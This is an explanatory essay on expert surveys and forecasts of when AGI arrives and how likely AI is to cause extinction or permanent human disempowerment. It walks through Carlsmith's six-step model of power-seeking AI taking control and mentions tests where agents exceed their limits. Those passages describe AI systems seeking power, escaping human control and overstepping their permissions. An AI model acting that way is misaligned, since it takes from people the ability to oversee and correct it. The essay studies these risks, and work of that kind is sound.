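AI Impacts, a research group, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI. In 2016 the respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. In 2023, with 2,778 respondents, the date was 2047. AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date moved to 2042, based on 1,580 usable responses.

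The same AI Impacts survey also asked when machines could do every occupation, and that forecast reached 50% only in 2098, 56 years after the 2042 date for every task. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the gap makes little sense, and AI Impacts is unsure why it is so large. Quoting 2042 alone leaves out how much the forecast changes with the wording of the question.

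The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a strong record of predicting events. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from April and May 2026, in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' two answers together imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, partly because the definition requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

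Respondents to a survey by the technology site Cybernews expect AGI much sooner. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* says 103 published AI researchers answered from 1 to 9 October 2026. About 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 4% thought it impossible. Yet 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Only 6% thought superintelligence existed. Even if the 103 had been a random sample, a result near 50% could be about ten points off.

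This is probably the survey that *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covered on 7 November. More than half of the respondents in Sandle's report favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but this policy view doesn't show when they expect AGI.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, had two questions on the subject in its July 2026 list. About 1,800 people had answered one and 1,900 the other.

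| Forecasters | When they answered | What has to happen | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' respondents | December 2024 | machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' respondents | December 2024 | machines can do every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats top professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
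| Metaculus | by July 2026 | "weakly general" AI, which passes a short list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | by July 2026 | a general system that passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |

The Metaculus dates are older than METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, so they don't show how Metaculus forecasters reacted to it. Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project, reacted immediately. He had pushed his forecast back since the project published its *AI 2027* scenario, but he now wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi says METR's report moved many people towards earlier dates.

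METR's staff measured how fast one company's models were improving. Predicting a date for superintelligence also requires guessing how long the acceleration will last. Ajeya Cotra of METR says that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She also told critics of the redactions that the debate most needs far more and better evidence. According to Mother Jones, most people who worry about such risks still think they are a few years away.

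### What people mean by a 10% risk

The most quoted figure from AI Impacts comes from a question that combines control and catastrophe, asking how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no deadline and also covers harm that people cause using AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who answered in 2023. In the 2024 survey, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%.

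Concern rose less than the doubled median suggests, since the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when fairly few people change their minds.

The disagreement between respondents is much larger than the change. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. Researchers in the Nordic countries are just as divided. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a newspaper poll that asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60% to 80%, others thought it was low,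 and still others thought nobody knew enough to give a figure.

People often leave out the wording of the question when they repeat the result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, describes the median as a 10% chance that "this technology kills us all". The question also covered disempowerment, which people could survive.

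Some AI researchers do give such a figure for extinction alone. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put it above 10% within the next decade. In its own summary, the newspaper writes "this decade", which would make the deadline about six years earlier. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers a series of video interviews with current and former staff of leading AI companies. In the series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving, who used to work there, says about half. The non-profit that made the series found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative.

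In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton told BBC radio that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years was 10% to 20%. That year he also said that his own impression was above 50%, but that he lowered it because colleagues whose opinions he respected disagreed. More recently, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, he told the BBC that a 10% chance, potentially within a decade, "doesn't seem unreasonable". If he meant this as his own estimate, it is more pessimistic than the 10% to 20% he gave in 2024, because a steady 10% per decade would amount to 27% over thirty years.

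NDTV also cites a study in which experts supposedly saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years. In that study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 separate risks and judged that 18 of them each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. "Catastrophic" meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so Hurricane Katrina, which cost more than $100 billion, would meet the financial threshold.

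| Who | Figure | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, AI Impacts | 10% | extinction or permanent disempowerment, at any time |
| Hubinger | more than 10% | extinction within ten years |
| Hinton | 10% | everyone killed, potentially within ten years |
| 272 experts | more than 10% for each of 18 risks | for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030 |

According to Insider.gr's summary of a Bloomberg article, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about another outcome, a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least a tenth of the world's people. That would be about 800 million deaths, far worse than $100 billion in losses, but most of humanity would survive and might still be in control.

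Few surveys ask only about control of AI, but *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, comes closer than most. Most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years, but only a minority, though a sizable one, greatly feared that AI would escape human control. They evidently saw early arrival and loss of control as separate issues.

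### Carlsmith's six steps

To show where such a number might come from, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gave each step a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had happened. He considered systems that have advanced skills, make plans and understand how power works in the real world.

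| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
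| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The total is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising it to more than 10%.

Of the three questions, the first step roughly covers arrival, the next four cover how people would lose control, and the last covers whether that would be a catastrophe. His 95% for the last step shows that he regards permanent disempowerment as catastrophic almost by itself, even if people survive. Someone content to live under Asimov's Machines would give a much lower number.

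Progress since 2021 bears most directly on the first two steps. Raising both to 95% gives an overall probability of about 9%. Raising steps 3 and 5 from 40% to 70% instead gives about 16%. The probabilities for steps 3 and 5 are much harder to settle, because step 3 depends on how well alignment methods will work on systems that don't exist yet, and step 5 on how well people would respond to a disaster that hasn't happened.

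Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected to this way of estimating, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People dislike writing down probabilities close to 100%, so the more steps a list has, the smaller the product gets. If each of six steps really has a 90% chance, the total is 53%, but someone who cautiously writes 80% for each gets 26%, about half that. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the later ones. By step 5, AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, which means people have controlled AI badly and may well go on doing so. The list also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, such as gradual disempowerment or a coup by people using AI.

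The reply is that a long list of steps doesn't force a low estimate, since six steps at 95% each multiply to 74%. The errors come from bad estimates of the steps, and a forecaster can look for them by also estimating the total directly and asking why the two answers differ. Direct estimates have their own bias, because a vivid story about a takeover can seem likely even though it requires many separate things to happen. Carlsmith's 5% estimate is therefore more useful for finding disagreements than for measuring the risk. Two people who put the risk at 2% and 30% can go through his list to find out which step they disagree about.

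### Whether forecasters have evidence for their numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, argued in September 2026 that people who forecast AI catastrophe have no evidence that others lack. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, their 2024 essay, explains the problem. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from orbits and physics. But AI has never driven a species to extinction or taken over a society, and no established theory predicts when it would, so forecasters have only their personal judgement. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety specialist at OpenAI, similarly complains in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence.

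A good record on other questions is only limited evidence that a forecaster can estimate the risk of extinction. Someone who has made hundreds of predictions about elections and prices can check whether the things she called 10% likely happened about a tenth of the time, but she gets no such feedback about extinction. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants, including superforecasters and AI experts, argued for months about risks to humanity. Both groups saw much the same arguments, but at the end the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

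This is a good reason not to base a law on the difference between 5% and 10%. But governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe even when nobody can calculate its probability, and deciding to do nothing also depends on a judgement about the risk. There is evidence about parts of the argument, such as how often agents exceed their limits in tests. It can make one estimate of Carlsmith's fourth step more reasonable than another, though it can't give an exact number.

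The fact that many people say 10% is very weak evidence that 10% is right. Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10.0%, and nine tenths of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. In 2023, the same share of human researchers answered between 0% and 70%. Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing their training data, including published surveys. People also read the surveys, and Hinton openly adjusts his number towards other people's, so a hundred similar estimates may contain far fewer than a hundred independent judgements.

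### Wording and who responds

AI Impacts' results show how much wording can matter. In 2023 it asked some researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the general question. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so their median should have been no higher if both groups held consistent views. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine.

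The critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that asking about extinction promotes the idea of it. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that a team at University College London avoided this by asking more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey as probably the largest of its kind. Very few answers were about extinction, and Portfolio reports that 3% of respondents named existential risk.

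The result doesn't contradict AI Impacts, because the questions differ. Someone may think that AI has a small chance of causing a catastrophe and still worry most about its more ordinary harms. AI Impacts' respondents showed this pattern when asked about the next thirty years. 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

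Forecasters and readers can also misunderstand questions. According to the comments on *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report on the panel after readers noticed that it presented the answers to one question as ordinary probabilities, when people were predicting how the panel would later judge AI's progress. The panel's AGI forecast is similarly about whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists.

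Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts invited took part in the latest survey, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. In a forum discussion titled *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano calculated how this could affect the 2023 results. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, the 40% of respondents who gave at least a 10% risk would represent only about 20% of researchers. The same assumption would reduce the latest survey's 51% to about 26%, and the true median would be below 10%.

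Nobody knows whether worried researchers really are three times as likely to respond. AI Impacts took steps against this kind of bias and found in 2023 that most groups it could compare, such as people at different career stages, had responded at similar rates. It can't compare response rates by level of worry, because it doesn't know how worried the people who ignored the invitation were. The survey's leader argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that misunderstandings have made the survey look less reliable than it is. Another likely bias works in the opposite direction, because the survey probably includes too few researchers from leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. In interviews by Field and colleagues, company researchers were less sceptical about explosive progress than academics, so including more of them might bring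 the arrival dates forward.

### The record on recent progress

Many expert forecasts of AI's abilities have been too low. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI reached that score in July 2025. AI Impacts' 50% date moved 19 years closer in the eight years between its first and latest surveys. Even well-informed people were surprised in 2026. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, whereas METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up at about two times, mostly because of AI.

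The Forecasting Research Institute's panel may also be underestimating AI progress. On 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave an even chance of eight hours by 2030. That year-end forecast implies the horizon doubling about every seven months, compared with about every four months in recent estimates. At the four-month rate, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027. In a separate 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

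These are good reasons to think the median date should be earlier than 2050, but not to accept the earliest forecast. METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and the institute's definition of AGI includes occupations that depend more on judgement than on programming. Bold forecasts have also been wrong, including Hinton's about radiologists and Amodei's about when AI would write 90% of code.

The record is much weaker evidence about danger. A forecaster who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics has learned that AI improves faster than she thought, but not whether it will obey people or whether they could stop it if it didn't. In Carlsmith's calculation, faster progress would justify raising the 65% for the first step. Even raising it to 100%, with the other steps unchanged, would increase his total only from about 5% to about 8%.
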